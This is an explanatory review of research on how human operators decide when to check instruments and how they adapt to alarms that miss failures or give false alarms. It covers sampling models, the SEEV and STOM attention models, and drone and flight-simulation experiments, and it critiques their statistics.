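*A* is the typical size of the signal's swings, *E* is the reading error the task allows, *K* is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and *C* is a fixed time for moving the eyes. Adding up *T* for all the instruments shows whether one person can monitor them, so a designer could use the total to decide whether to add another dial to a cockpit. If looks average 0.4 seconds, a person can make 2.5 a second, so the dials' bandwidths cannot add up to more than 1.25 cycles per second.

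The early results fitted the theory well. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment that Senders published in 1964. Five people watched four dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Glances per second rose linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, somewhat steeper than the predicted 2.

The fit was much worse when Senders and colleagues filmed high-school students watching six dials, with a total bandwidth chosen to keep the students almost fully occupied. The slope was only 1.34, even after correcting for repeated looks at the same dial, which appear on film as one long look. The students looked at the slowest dial about 0.22 times a second, when the theory required 0.06, and at the fastest 0.82 times a second, when it required 0.96.

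Senders and colleagues thought that forgetting might explain part of this. The theory called for gaps of more than ten seconds between looks at the slowest dials, and by then a student might have forgotten the last reading. The test signals may also have contributed, because they were sums of sine waves and possibly easy to predict. When two of the students watched random noise instead, the slope moved closer to 2, but they still looked at the slow dials too often.

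The theory itself also had a problem, which Senders and colleagues acknowledged. Operators rarely need to reconstruct a gauge's whole history. They usually just want to know whether it is within safe limits, and the students had been doing this simpler job too. Senders and colleagues explained that looks had risen in proportion to bandwidth in the earlier experiment because all the signals had equal power and the same limits. If one pointer had swung more widely than another, or had a tighter limit, bandwidth alone would not have predicted how often people looked.

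### Looking again when the risk is high enough

Senders and colleagues therefore also proposed models in which the timing of the next look depends on the last reading. A gauge close to its limit needs another look soon, while one in the middle of its range can wait. In one version, the operator looks again at the time *τ* when:

*ρ*(*τ*)*Y* + *nσ*√(1 − *ρ*(*τ*)²) = *L*

*Y* is the last reading, measured from the gauge's average, *L* is the limit and *σ* is the standard deviation of the readings. *ρ*(*τ*) is the correlation between readings taken *τ* seconds apart, which falls as *τ* grows. The first term is the best forecast of the gauge's present value. The second is a margin for uncertainty, where *n* depends on how much risk the operator will accept.

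Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, the correlation between readings decays exponentially with time, falling to 37 per cent after 30 seconds, and the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance that the gauge is over the limit. If the last reading was average, the operator can wait 20 seconds before looking again. If it was halfway from the average to the limit, the operator should look again after 4 seconds, and if it was three-quarters of the way, after less than one second.

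Senders could not test this idea properly because he had not recorded the pointers' positions in sync with people's eye movements. Eisma and colleagues tested it with 86 university students, who watched videos of six dials and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed its threshold. The probability that a student would look at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed, as a model based on the last reading would predict, and the students did not check the dials at regular intervals.

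Senders and colleagues noted that how much risk an operator should accept depends on the burden of looking and the harm of letting a value go out of limits. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, applied the same reasoning to a jet pilot who must divide attention among many instruments. The urgency of looking at each instrument is the risk of not looking, which Eisma and colleagues explain is the probability that the pointer will exceed its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences. This risk grows from the moment the pilot looks away and returns to zero with the next look. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest current risk, so the pilot may need to check a slow gauge more often than a fast one if exceeding its limit would be much more serious.

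In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Thomas Sheridan (1970) asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks if each look is also a chance to reset the controls. To estimate the value of a look beforehand, the supervisor considers what it might reveal, works out how much better the controls could be set in each case, and averages the gains. Looking is worthwhile when the average gain is greater than what the supervisor gives up by looking. The rule for checking in silence follows the same principle.

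A simplified case shows how the trade-off works. Return to the plant, but suppose now that a missed failure does damage of 100 in every interval until the operator finds it. If the alarm misses *m* failures per interval and the operator checks every *t* intervals, each failure lasts for half of that gap on average. The cost per interval is then 1/*t* for checking plus 100*m* × *t*/2 for damage, and it is lowest when:

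*t* = √(2/100*m*)

The better alarm misses 5 failures in 10,000 intervals, so the operator should check about every 6.3 intervals. The poorer one misses 40, so the operator should check about every 2.2 intervals. That is less than three times as often, even though the poorer alarm misses eight times as many failures. Some checking is still worthwhile with a good alarm, as long as missed failures persist and a later check can still limit the damage.

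### Where real operators depart from the models

All these calculations assume that the probabilities and costs are known, but an operator has to learn them from experience. Senders and colleagues observed this learning by accident when the fastest dial did not work during one student's recording session. She looked at the motionless dial 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth. She took several minutes to learn that the dial no longer needed watching, even though a working one should, in theory, be checked every second. An operator in a plant where failures are rare would take far longer to learn that an alarm misses one failure in twenty.

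The sampling models also leave out the physical effort of looking. Eisma and colleagues found that people's looks matched the sampling theorem better when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than at its edges. Most of the models treat instruments as independent, although real gauges often move together, so reading one gives information about another. People may not take advantage of this. When Senders and colleagues made two dials correlate at 0.9, only one of five students noticed, and the students gave the pair nearly as much attention as two unrelated dials.

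People also seem reluctant to wait as long as the models recommend. Sheridan and Rouse had participants predict a randomly varying signal and choose how far ahead to predict. The participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were optimal, much as the students had looked too often at the slowest dials.

This may not be a mistake, because someone who forgets readings quickly, or who worries more about a missed failure than the experimenter assumed, has good reason to look sooner. Sheridan and Rouse allowed for this by finding the parameter values that would have made each person's choices closest to optimal and comparing them with the task's real values. Researchers who use an optimal checking rate to decide whether an operator is complacent need the same caution, because the rate is only as accurate as the costs and probabilities used to calculate it.

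## What makes operators switch tasks when no alarm sounds?

To check a gauge when no alarm has sounded, an operator has to interrupt other work unprompted. Models of optimal sampling give the best time to do this, but people often stay with their current task. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes the crew of an L-1011 airliner who became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear failure that they stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades. The crew knew that altitude mattered more, so knowing a task's importance isn't always enough to make people switch to it.

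### Acting on a schedule and acting on a signal

Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004), in *Nurses' reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, place operators on a continuum from those who act only in response to events such as alarms to those who start every action themselves, usually on a schedule. The more dependable the alarms are, the more likely an operator is to wait for them.

Routine tasks and alarm responses also affect each other. If a nurse skips a routine task, an infant is more likely to deteriorate and set off an alarm. Answering every alarm leaves the nurse no time for routine tasks.

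In Bitan and Meyer's two experiments with three stations, participants adapted to how often each station needed intervention relative to the others. If they had responded only to the warning cues, they would have had no reason to inspect a busy station more than a quiet one until a cue appeared. The cues' characteristics also affected how far participants relied on and complied with the warnings. The accuracy of the cues would have made no difference if participants had worked only from their own sense of each station's needs. Bitan and Meyer concluded that people combine a warning with other information, including what they already know about the system, when deciding what to do next.

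The nurses seemed to do the same. Over almost 31 hours, a computer logged the alarms from one infant's monitor at a time while an observer pressed a button whenever a nurse treated that infant. Each monitor sounded about 17 times an hour, so a nurse responsible for three infants would hear an alarm from at least one of them about 19 per cent of the time.

In any given minute, the chance that a nurse would treat the infant was about 11 per cent. It was no higher in the minute after an oxygen-saturation alarm, by far the most common kind, at about 10 per cent. But when an oxygen alarm lasted more than five seconds, the chance rose to 20 per cent.

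Sicker infants might have more long alarms and receive more treatment, which would produce this difference even if the alarms had no influence. Bitan and colleagues therefore compared the treatment rate after an alarm with the overall rate for the same infant. The rate was still higher after an alarm for infants whom the nurses treated often, but not for the others. The observers could not tell what had prompted any particular visit, but nurses seem to have noted an alarm, continued what they were doing, and sometimes treated that infant sooner than they had planned.

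According to Bitan and colleagues, an alarm should trigger an immediate response only if it is the operator's sole source of credible information, the response takes priority over everything else, and the operator has no other scheduled work to do with the system. Few people who supervise complex systems work under all three conditions.

### Where people look next

SEEV is a model of where people look, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly a part of the display catches the eye, and effort is the work of moving the gaze there. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks they are to see something new there, which depends partly on how fast the information changes. Value is the importance of the task multiplied by how relevant that part of the display is to the task.

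A simple form of the model is:

Attractiveness = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

Researchers can weight the terms differently to suit the setting. The simulation recalculates an attractiveness score for every area about three times a second. The eye then moves or stays put at random, with probabilities proportional to these scores.

Here are some invented scores for a drone pilot who is looking at the ground image:

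| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground image | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Gauges, silent alarm that rarely misses | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| Gauges, silent alarm that often misses | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 3 |
| Gauges, alarm sounding | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8 |

If these are the only two areas and the alarm is silent, the chance that the pilot looks at the gauges next is 17 per cent when the alarm rarely misses failures and 38 per cent when it often misses them. The chance is 62 per cent when the alarm is sounding. In this example, unprompted checks become more frequent because the pilot expects to learn more from the gauges, even though nothing on the screen has changed. A flashing light beside the gauges would also add salience.

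Expectancy and value also feature in the theories of optimal sampling that the model derives from. A version based on expected value predicts where a person *should* look to gather the most important information. Wickens and colleagues cite studies in which experts came closer to this ideal than less skilled operators did. Salience and effort can lead operators to depart from the ideal, so they may look too rarely at a dull gauge at the far edge of a panel even if they know how important it is.

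The model has done fairly well in cockpits. In a study by Wickens, Sebok and Bzost, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with how pilots scanned a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. Predicting whether pilots notice a particular event is harder, because a pilot with good scanning habits may still be looking elsewhere when something unexpected happens. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) used an extended version of the model to predict how often pilots missed events, with data from 35 studies. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual miss rates, accounting for about half of the variation.

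### When people change tasks

A look at a gauge can take less than a second, but diagnosing a fault may take minutes. The strategic task overload management (STOM) model applies the reasoning of SEEV to choices between these longer tasks. It covers people who have too many tasks to do at once and must do them in sequence. NASA funded the work, and the model's designers had in mind an astronaut facing the sudden failure of a life-critical automated system.

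The model works in repeated steps:

1. The operator is doing one task while others wait.
2. At each step, he or she either continues or switches. All else being equal, the chance of continuing is about 60 per cent.
3. A waiting task becomes more attractive if it is easy, interesting, salient or high in priority.
4. The current task's priority, interest and difficulty affect how strongly it holds the operator. Salience plays no part here, because it concerns how a task calls attention to itself from outside.
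5. If the operator switches, the chosen task becomes the current one and the process starts again.

The 60 per cent comes from a meta-analysis of 25 estimates, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent. In most of these experiments, participants had to do two simple tasks equally often and in random order, so someone with no preference would have switched half the time. Participants switched less often than that, which fits the idea that changing tasks takes effort. In eleven experiments that offered a choice between an easier and a harder task, people chose the easier one 63 per cent of the time.

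The strength of this reluctance may differ in a control room. Each step in the model lasts about 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots in one flight simulation spent on a task. With a 60 per cent chance of staying at each step, a person would spend an average of only 1.75 seconds on a task. The other attributes would have to lengthen this time a great deal to explain why someone works on a fault for several minutes. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data concern choices made within about a second, and that nobody has settled how time spent on a task affects the urge to leave it.

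Unprompted checks are easy to neglect, partly because they are often dull and have no salience, meaning that nothing draws the operator's attention to them. A ringing phone draws people away from a task better than a message on a screen, and either works better than memory alone. Checking a gauge when no alarm sounds depends on prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later without a reminder.

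STOM also has no term for expectancy. If an alarm starts missing more failures, the model predicts no change in how often the operator checks the gauges, unless the change affects one of the other attributes. Bitan and Meyer's participants, however, adjusted to how often stations needed attention. SEEV is therefore the better guide to brief unprompted checks, while STOM better explains why an operator absorbed in another task makes none.

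### A robotic arm and a failing life-support system

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model for NASA with two realistic astronaut tasks. (The abstract lists 56 participants and the methods section lists 54.) One task was to supervise a spacecraft's air supply and repair occasional faults such as leaks and stuck valves. The other was to move a robotic arm with an imaginary astronaut attached to its end. Half of the experiment's design varied the arm task's difficulty by having some participants steer by hand and others supervise an autopilot. Everyone had to stop the arm before giving the air supply more than a glance, so the tasks could not overlap for long.

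For six trials, a decision aid diagnosed each fault and helped with the repair. On the seventh, the aid offered no advice when a fault occurred. A head tracker recorded which task participants were facing. They turned towards the air supply more during a fault than before it, and more when the arm was on autopilot than when they steered it. In the autopilot group, the share of time spent on the air supply during a fault rose from 73 per cent with the aid to 83 per cent without it.

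Participants also rated the tasks on the model's attributes. The original formula added priority, interest and salience and subtracted difficulty, on the assumption that people prefer easy tasks. Wickens and colleagues changed it to:

Attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

This version accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in attention across eight conditions, which combined the arm's control mode, the phase of the air-supply task, and whether the trial included the aid.

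The figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only eight data points, and the researchers dropped priority and reversed the sign of difficulty after seeing the results. Some of the ratings came from only 11 participants, and the researchers inferred how much harder the last fault was from a separate analysis of workload. The result shows that a simple formula can describe the data, but the researchers did not predict it.

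Difficulty may affect task switching in two ways. People choosing among waiting tasks tend to pick an easy one, but once they have started a hard task they tend to stay with it, perhaps because switching would make them lose track of what they were doing. The 2015 meta-analysis had found too few studies to test the second tendency. Another, simpler explanation for the NASA result is that harder faults take longer to repair.

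The experiment provided little evidence about priority because the instructions gave both tasks equal importance. The journal version, *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016), provides better evidence from an added experiment with four tasks. Priority had no influence there either, while difficulty again had two different effects. Earlier findings on priority were mixed. In one flight simulation, it affected how long pilots stayed on a task but not clearly whether they switched to it. In a driving experiment, people told to put steering first favoured it over dialling a phone.

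One suggested reason for priority's weak effect is that people notice how difficult and interesting a task is the whole time they do it, but hear about its priority only in the instructions beforehand. If so, telling operators that monitoring is important may do little to make them check.

### Alarms and switching between robots

An alarm makes a waiting task easier to notice, and it can also determine which task the operator does next. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether directing operators this way helps. Participants supervised simulated robots that searched an office building for disaster victims. They watched the robots' camera feeds, marked victims on a map, and took manual control of any robot that failed.

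In the first experiment, 30 people each controlled six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a panel showing every failed robot, and a display showing one failure at a time in order of occurrence. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered.

The full panel helped participants find failures sooner, cutting the cumulative delay before they selected a failed robot from 1,210 seconds without alarms to 933. They also turned sooner to robots that had a victim in view, although the alarms gave no information about victims. Not having to look for failures may have freed some of their attention. With one alarm at a time, neither delay was clearly shorter than without alarms, and participants did not find more victims overall in any condition.

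Participants left robots alone for longer with the single-alarm display than without alarms (1,887 seconds versus 1,629). They may have been relying on the alarms, but the display also hid other failures until the participant had dealt with the current one, so some robots may have been left alone because their failures were not yet shown.

The second experiment had 30 participants, eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to fix. Queueing theory shows that doing the shortest job first gets the most jobs done in a given time. Lewis and colleagues therefore expected operators to do better with a display that presented alarms in this order than with one that let them choose.

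| Alarm display | Failures fixed | Victims missed | False victim marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures at once | 17.8 | 15 | 1.13 |
| One at a time, shortest repair first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.20 |
| One at a time, in order of occurrence | 15.7 | 11 | 2.00 |

Participants fixed no more failures with the shortest-first display than with the full panel. Those who used the full panel missed the most victims, even though the instructions made finding victims the main task and repairs secondary. This fits the idea that salience can outweigh priority. Lewis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that choosing among several failed robots itself takes attention away from the cameras. But participants again found about the same number of victims in every condition, so the evidence for a loss on the main task is mixed.

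One possible reason dictating the next robot did not work better is that the system sent people to distant parts of the building, where they had to get their bearings again. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, went back to the data and measured the distance between each robot a participant selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, alarms of either kind led to slightly longer jumps than people made when they found failures for themselves. The average distance was 21.4 without alarms, 22.7 with one alarm at a time and 23.1 with the full panel.

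But the two alarm displays did not differ, and there were no significant differences in the second experiment. Distance could not explain why participants did better when they chose for themselves. Losing the choice may have made switching less efficient, or the system's order may have conflicted with what participants intended to do next. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly.

### Chimes for a dull shift

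The task-switching model describes people with too much to do, but many supervisors have too little. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried using sound to bring supervisors' attention back to the job. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which the best performer was distracted only 10 per cent of the time, while the second-best was distracted about 45 per cent of the time but kept switching back to the job in a regular cycle. If returning regularly mattered more than paying constant attention, a prompt might help other people do it.

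Nine students each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. Each session had only six targets to find, and the necessary work took 2.1 per cent of the time. Participants could read, eat, talk and use their laptops. The chimes followed a fixed cycle of more and less frequent sounds, unrelated to events in the simulation.

The chimes had no significant effect on performance or on how participants divided their attention. There was little boredom to relieve, because participants gave the display their full attention 64 per cent of the time and were completely distracted only 12 per cent of the time. They also found extra things to do, such as changing a search area, and were busy for about seven times as long as the job required. Some found the chimes confusing because they were already paying attention when the sound prompted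 them to.

One participant's attention did follow the chimes. He was the most distracted person in the sessions with chimes, and he scored above the group's average with them but below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues took this as a sign that alerts might help distracted operators. The evidence is very weak. His own score was lower with the chimes, though that was also his first session. If the chimes had no effect on anyone, testing nine people separately at the usual 5 per cent level would still give at least one significant result about 37 per cent of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

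A scheduled chime can remind an operator to look, but it gives no reason to expect a problem at that moment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggested investigating alerts that depend on the operator's behaviour or the state of the mission, so that people who are already watching would not hear them.

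## How do operators adapt to alarms that miss failures?

In theory, operators should make more unprompted checks when their alarm misses more failures. Two eye-tracking experiments tested whether people do this and what they lose by checking more.

### Where the drone pilots looked

In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, each of the 39 student pilots flew one practice leg and nine test legs. They met ten failures in all, some in calm flight and others while they were busy inspecting something on the ground. Beforehand, the experimenters told pilots who had an alert whether it was perfectly reliable and, if not, whether it tended towards false alarms or misses, but not how often it would be wrong.

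| | No alert | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the gauges, calm flight | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the ground image, calm flight | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged objects found, calm flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay to first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures reported, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

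Here the share of gaze on the gauges in calm flight measures reliance, and the delay before the first look measures compliance.

Pilots in the miss-prone group spent more than three times as much of their gaze on the gauges as pilots with a perfect alert, so they relied much less on their own alert's silence. Yet when the alert sounded, they looked at the gauges just as quickly. If errors of any kind simply made pilots distrust the alert, both measures should have worsened. These pilots seem to have learned, or accepted from the briefing, that they should obey the alert when it sounded but could rely little on its silence.

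Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots without an alert took after a failure. During busy periods they reported only 42 per cent of failures, although their alert missed just one in ten. They must therefore have failed to answer many true alerts, or answered them too late to count.

### The puzzle of the false-alarm group

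Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert directed 11.3 per cent of their gaze at the gauges, about twice the share of pilots with the perfect alert and not significantly less than that of pilots with no alert. This conflicts with Meyer's reasoning that false alarms should not affect how often pilots check the gauges when the alert is silent.

Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms make pilots generally distrustful, so they suspect that the whole system needs watching. There are more ordinary explanations for the extra looking. The alert missed one failure, so its silence was not completely trustworthy. The gaze figures cover calm flight as a whole, and the paper does not specify whether they exclude the moments after an alert. If they don't, some of the extra looking could be pilots checking false alarms. Researchers still dispute whether false alarms weaken reliance, and one experiment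 with this design cannot settle it.

The false-alarm group's gaze on the ground image, at 56.4 per cent, was close to the perfect-alert group's 58.7 per cent, which fits Meyer's prediction better. The two measures of reliance therefore conflict for the same pilots.

### What the extra checking did not buy

The miss-prone group looked at the gauges even more than the unaided pilots, but this could not improve detection in calm flight because every group reported every failure. The miss-prone group reported these failures about four seconds sooner than the unaided pilots, but so did the false-alarm group, which looked at the gauges less. The sound of the alert therefore probably explains most of the gain in speed.

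In busy periods, pilots with the miss-prone alert reported 58 per cent of failures, while pilots without an alert reported 92 per cent. Pilots with the miss-prone alert also took longer to report failures, averaging 14.8 seconds against 11.5. They looked at the gauges within about four seconds of an alert, so the delay probably came from failures that the alert missed. They may have checked the gauges often when they had time but stopped while inspecting a target, so they could miss a failure that the alert did not announce. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Wickens and colleagues did not analyse what share of the time pilots looked at the gauges in busy periods.

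Operators seem to have made the extra checks by paying less attention to the ground image, while gaze on the navigation map did not differ significantly between groups. The miss-prone group also found the fewest camouflaged objects, though the differences between groups were only marginally significant.

These results come from a small experiment. The statistics imply that the gaze analysis covered 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight in each group. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the difference in gauge-watching between the groups with miss-prone and false-alarm-prone alarms would have a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that pilots with miss-prone alarms watched the gauges more than unaided pilots is weaker, with a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.1.

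Unaided pilots took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges in busy periods but only 11.5 seconds to report a failure, which is hard to reconcile. Unreported failures cannot explain the gap, because counting each one as the full 30 seconds would raise the average time to report only to about 13 seconds. Some pilots may have noticed a failure in their peripheral vision, or the two averages may cover different failures. Either way, the 19-second average is a poor guide to how long an unaided pilot takes to discover a problem.

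Each pilot faced only ten failures, which were hardly enough to work out the alert's miss rate from experience. If an alarm misses three failures out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run miss rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. With one miss out of ten, it is from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Because these intervals overlap so much, the groups' different habits may have come more from the briefing than from what the pilots saw in flight.

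### Learning a miss rate in half an hour

To study the learning itself, Onnasch and colleagues gave people more failures and less information. Their 65 engineering students did three tasks at once in a flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They kept a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and watched four engine gauges. When an engine failed, the pointer on its gauge jumped by two units and wavered around the new position until the student pressed the right key. If the student didn't press it within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself and the computer recorded a miss.

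One group of 13 students watched the gauges without an alarm. Four other groups of 13 had a red light above the gauges that came on when an engine failed, but they still had to find the faulty gauge themselves. The light never gave a false alarm, and these four groups differed only in how many failures it missed. The experimenters told students that the alarm was not perfectly reliable but didn't give a figure. They also said that all three tasks mattered equally. After a ten-minute practice, students worked through three ten-minute blocks with 16 failures in each.

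*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), an earlier account of the experiment, reports the share of the alarm's misses that students caught themselves, a measure the later paper omits. The table combines both accounts. Joint detection is the share of all failures that the student and the alarm dealt with together.

| Failures the alarm caught | Alarm's misses per block | Joint detection | Alarm's misses caught by the student | Tracking error, block 1 | Tracking error, block 3 |
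|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73% | – | 132 | 125 |
| 68.75% | 5 of 16 | 91% | 75% | 118 | 127 |
| 75% | 4 of 16 | 92% | 71% | 136 | 127 |
| 87.5% | 2 of 16 | 93% | 58% | 145 | 128 |
| 93.75% | 1 of 16 | 96% | 51% | 138 | 130 |

Students with any of the four alarms missed fewer failures than unaided students, who missed about four in each block. Those with the poorest alarm missed about one and a half. The differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant, even though the poorest alarm missed five times as many failures as the best. Students made up most of the difference between the alarms by detecting failures the alarms missed. Those with the poorest alarm detected 91 per cent of failures, compared with the 69 per cent it would have announced, while those with the best alarm added only two percentage points.

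Compliance was nearly perfect in every group. Joint detection and the share of the alarm's misses that students caught imply that they dealt with at least 97 per cent of the failures it signalled. Such high compliance is to be expected when an alarm is never false, and it means that any difference between the groups must lie in what students did while the alarm was silent.

When the alarm missed a failure, students caught it 75 per cent of the time with the poorest alarm but 51 per cent of the time with the best. Students with a good alarm may have stopped looking for its mistakes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The 51 per cent is also based on little data. The best alarm missed only three failures per student in the whole experiment, and students caught 20 of the 39.

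### How checking grew, and what it cost

Students with the two best alarms spent a small and steady share of their gaze on the gauges in all three blocks. Those whose alarm caught 75 per cent of failures looked at the gauges somewhat more, but also steadily. In the group with the poorest alarm, which still announced more than two-thirds of all failures, the share grew considerably from block to block, much as it did among students who had no alarm. By this measure, the poorest alarm did not reduce how much its users looked at the gauges.

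Students with the poorest alarm looked more as time went on, but so did the unaided students, who had no alarm to lose confidence in. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students with the poorest alarm gradually discovered its misses and began to compensate. Perhaps all the students were learning how often engines failed and how easily they could miss a shifted pointer, and only the better alarms made it unnecessary to act on this.

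Students formed a fair idea of how good their alarm was. After the second block, those with the poorest alarm rated it 67 per cent reliable on average, and those with the best rated it 87 per cent. They did this without seeing most of the evidence directly. A gauge reset itself after ten seconds and gave no sign that a failure had been missed, so students could count only the alarm's misses that they caught themselves. Judged on those alone, the poorest alarm would have seemed about 75 per cent reliable and the best about 97 per cent. All four groups rated their alarms about 8 to 12 points lower than such estimates, perhaps because they had been warned that the alarm was imperfect, or because they guessed that they were overlooking some failures.

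Students took the time for the extra looks from the tracking task. Gaze on the cursor fell most in the group with the poorest alarm, and this was the only group whose tracking got worse. Its error was 8 per cent higher in the third block than in the first, while the error in the other groups fell by 5 to 12 per cent. It makes sense that tracking suffered, because the cursor drifts away as soon as the student stops steering. Fuel management improved with practice in all groups, with no significant difference between them.

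The group with the poorest alarm began with the best tracking and ended level with the other groups, including the unaided students. Onnasch and colleagues had predicted that its tracking would fall below the unaided group's, but it did not. They suggest that these students at first neglected the gauges in favour of the cursor and then corrected themselves. However, all the alarm groups had received the same vague warning, so it isn't obvious why only this one started that way. With 13 people in a group, a few good trackers could have produced the early lead by chance, in which case the later fall was partly a return to the average.

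The better alarms did not improve tracking either. Students who had them looked at the cursor more, but by the last block they steered no better than unaided students. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that everyone was already tracking as well as they could, so the attention that a good alarm freed could not improve their tracking.

### Alarm periods and silent periods

An overall share of gaze mixes responses to the alarm with unprompted checks, so Onnasch and colleagues divided each block. An alarm period began when the light came on and ended when the student reset the right gauge, or after ten seconds. They counted the rest of the block as silence. (They could not do this for the unaided group, which had no alarm.)

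Operators with the poorest alarm increased their checking only while the alarm was silent. During alarms, all four groups spent a shrinking share of their gaze on the gauges as the blocks went by, perhaps because they became quicker at finding the faulty one, and the alarm's miss rate made no visible difference. A total for the whole block would have combined the rise during silence with the fall during alarms. This is the clearest evidence in either experiment that misses change what people do when an alarm is silent but not how they respond when it sounds.

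The separation was incomplete, because in the later blocks students with the two better alarms looked at the cursor more than the others did, even while the red light was on. For the gauges, the statistics confirm that gaze changed differently over time in silence and during alarms, but only for all four groups together. The conclusion that the rise in silence was specific to the group with the poorest alarm is based on the pattern of averages.

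The silent periods also included the failures that the alarm missed. A student who spotted one had to look at the gauges a little longer to deal with it, and that time counted as gaze in silence. The rise in pure checking is therefore a little smaller than it appears. Each block had five such failures, lasting at most ten seconds each, so dealing with them took up at most 50 of the 600 seconds.

The first account also reports fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The gauges' share of fixations rose from 30 to 34 per cent between the first and last blocks, with no significant difference between groups. The evidence for adaptation therefore depends on measuring how long the groups looked at the gauges, because they did not clearly differ in how many times their eyes stopped there. They may still have differed in how often they checked the gauges, since one look can include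 several fixations.

An engine failure lasted ten seconds, so a student had to look at the gauges at least 60 times in a block to be sure of seeing every failure, whatever the alarm. Those 60 looks would reveal 16 failures without an alarm, the five missed by the poorest alarm, or the one missed by the best. Checks made while the poorest alarm was silent would therefore find about a third as many failures as the same number of checks without an alarm, yet the two groups spent about the same share of their gaze on the gauges. Students with an alarm spent part of that share finding the faulty gauge after it went off, so we can't conclude that they checked too much.

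### Where the two experiments agree and differ

As Meyer's distinction predicts, people with a miss-prone alarm in both experiments watched the raw data more than people with a better one, took that extra attention from another task, and still responded promptly when the alarm sounded. The results differ on whether a poor alarm is better than none. In busy periods, drone pilots with the miss-prone alert reported far fewer failures than unaided pilots, whereas the engineering students detected more failures with even the poorest alarm than without one.

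How well people did without an alert explains some of this. Drone pilots had 30 seconds to notice a failure and reported nearly all of them, so an alert could add little and might do harm. The students had ten seconds and missed a quarter of the failures. The drone pilots' alert was also slightly less reliable and gave a false alarm. The students' poorest alarm caught just under 70 per cent of failures, close to a disputed threshold below which some researchers think an alarm stops being useful.

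Later work with the same simulation supports the basic finding. Avril, Valéry and Navarro tested 96 people with aids that detected problems and aids that also acted on them, each at four levels of reliability from 0 to 100 per cent. Participants spent the least time looking at the monitoring task when the detection aid was most reliable. The reliability of the aid that also acted on problems made no difference to where they looked.

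People may not adjust as well when they have several automated displays to watch. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants divided their gaze about equally among the three throughout the experiment, although it would have been more efficient to watch the least reliable display most closely. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people tend to form one level of trust for a whole system. In the two earlier experiments, each person had only one alarm to judge, so nobody needed to form separate levels of trust.

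A recent experiment seems to contradict the finding that checking increases. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task and a monitoring task over three sessions, with a signalling system that was 70 per cent reliable. Its reliability was close to that of the poorest alarm in Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, but people looked at the monitoring task less as time went on, and their trust in the system's performance rose.

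The kind of error may explain the difference. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, also used a system with 70 per cent reliability. That system gave 28 true alarms and 12 false ones in each block and never missed a failure. If the 2025 system was similar, there was never a failure when the alarm was silent, and people were right to check less as they learned this.

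### Beyond one short session

The students with the poorest alarm encountered 15 missed failures in half an hour. If a plant had one failure a week and an alarm that caught 95 per cent of them, an operator would encounter a missed failure about once in 20 weeks and would need almost six years to encounter 15. Laboratory studies like this show what people can learn with plenty of evidence, which most operators don't have.

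Onnasch and colleagues raise the opposite worry about time. Students may keep up heavy checking for 30 minutes but not for a whole shift, and tired operators might eventually let the monitoring or their other work collapse. They also doubt that their results apply to fields such as aviation, where designers set alarms to avoid misses, and think quality inspection in factories is a closer match.

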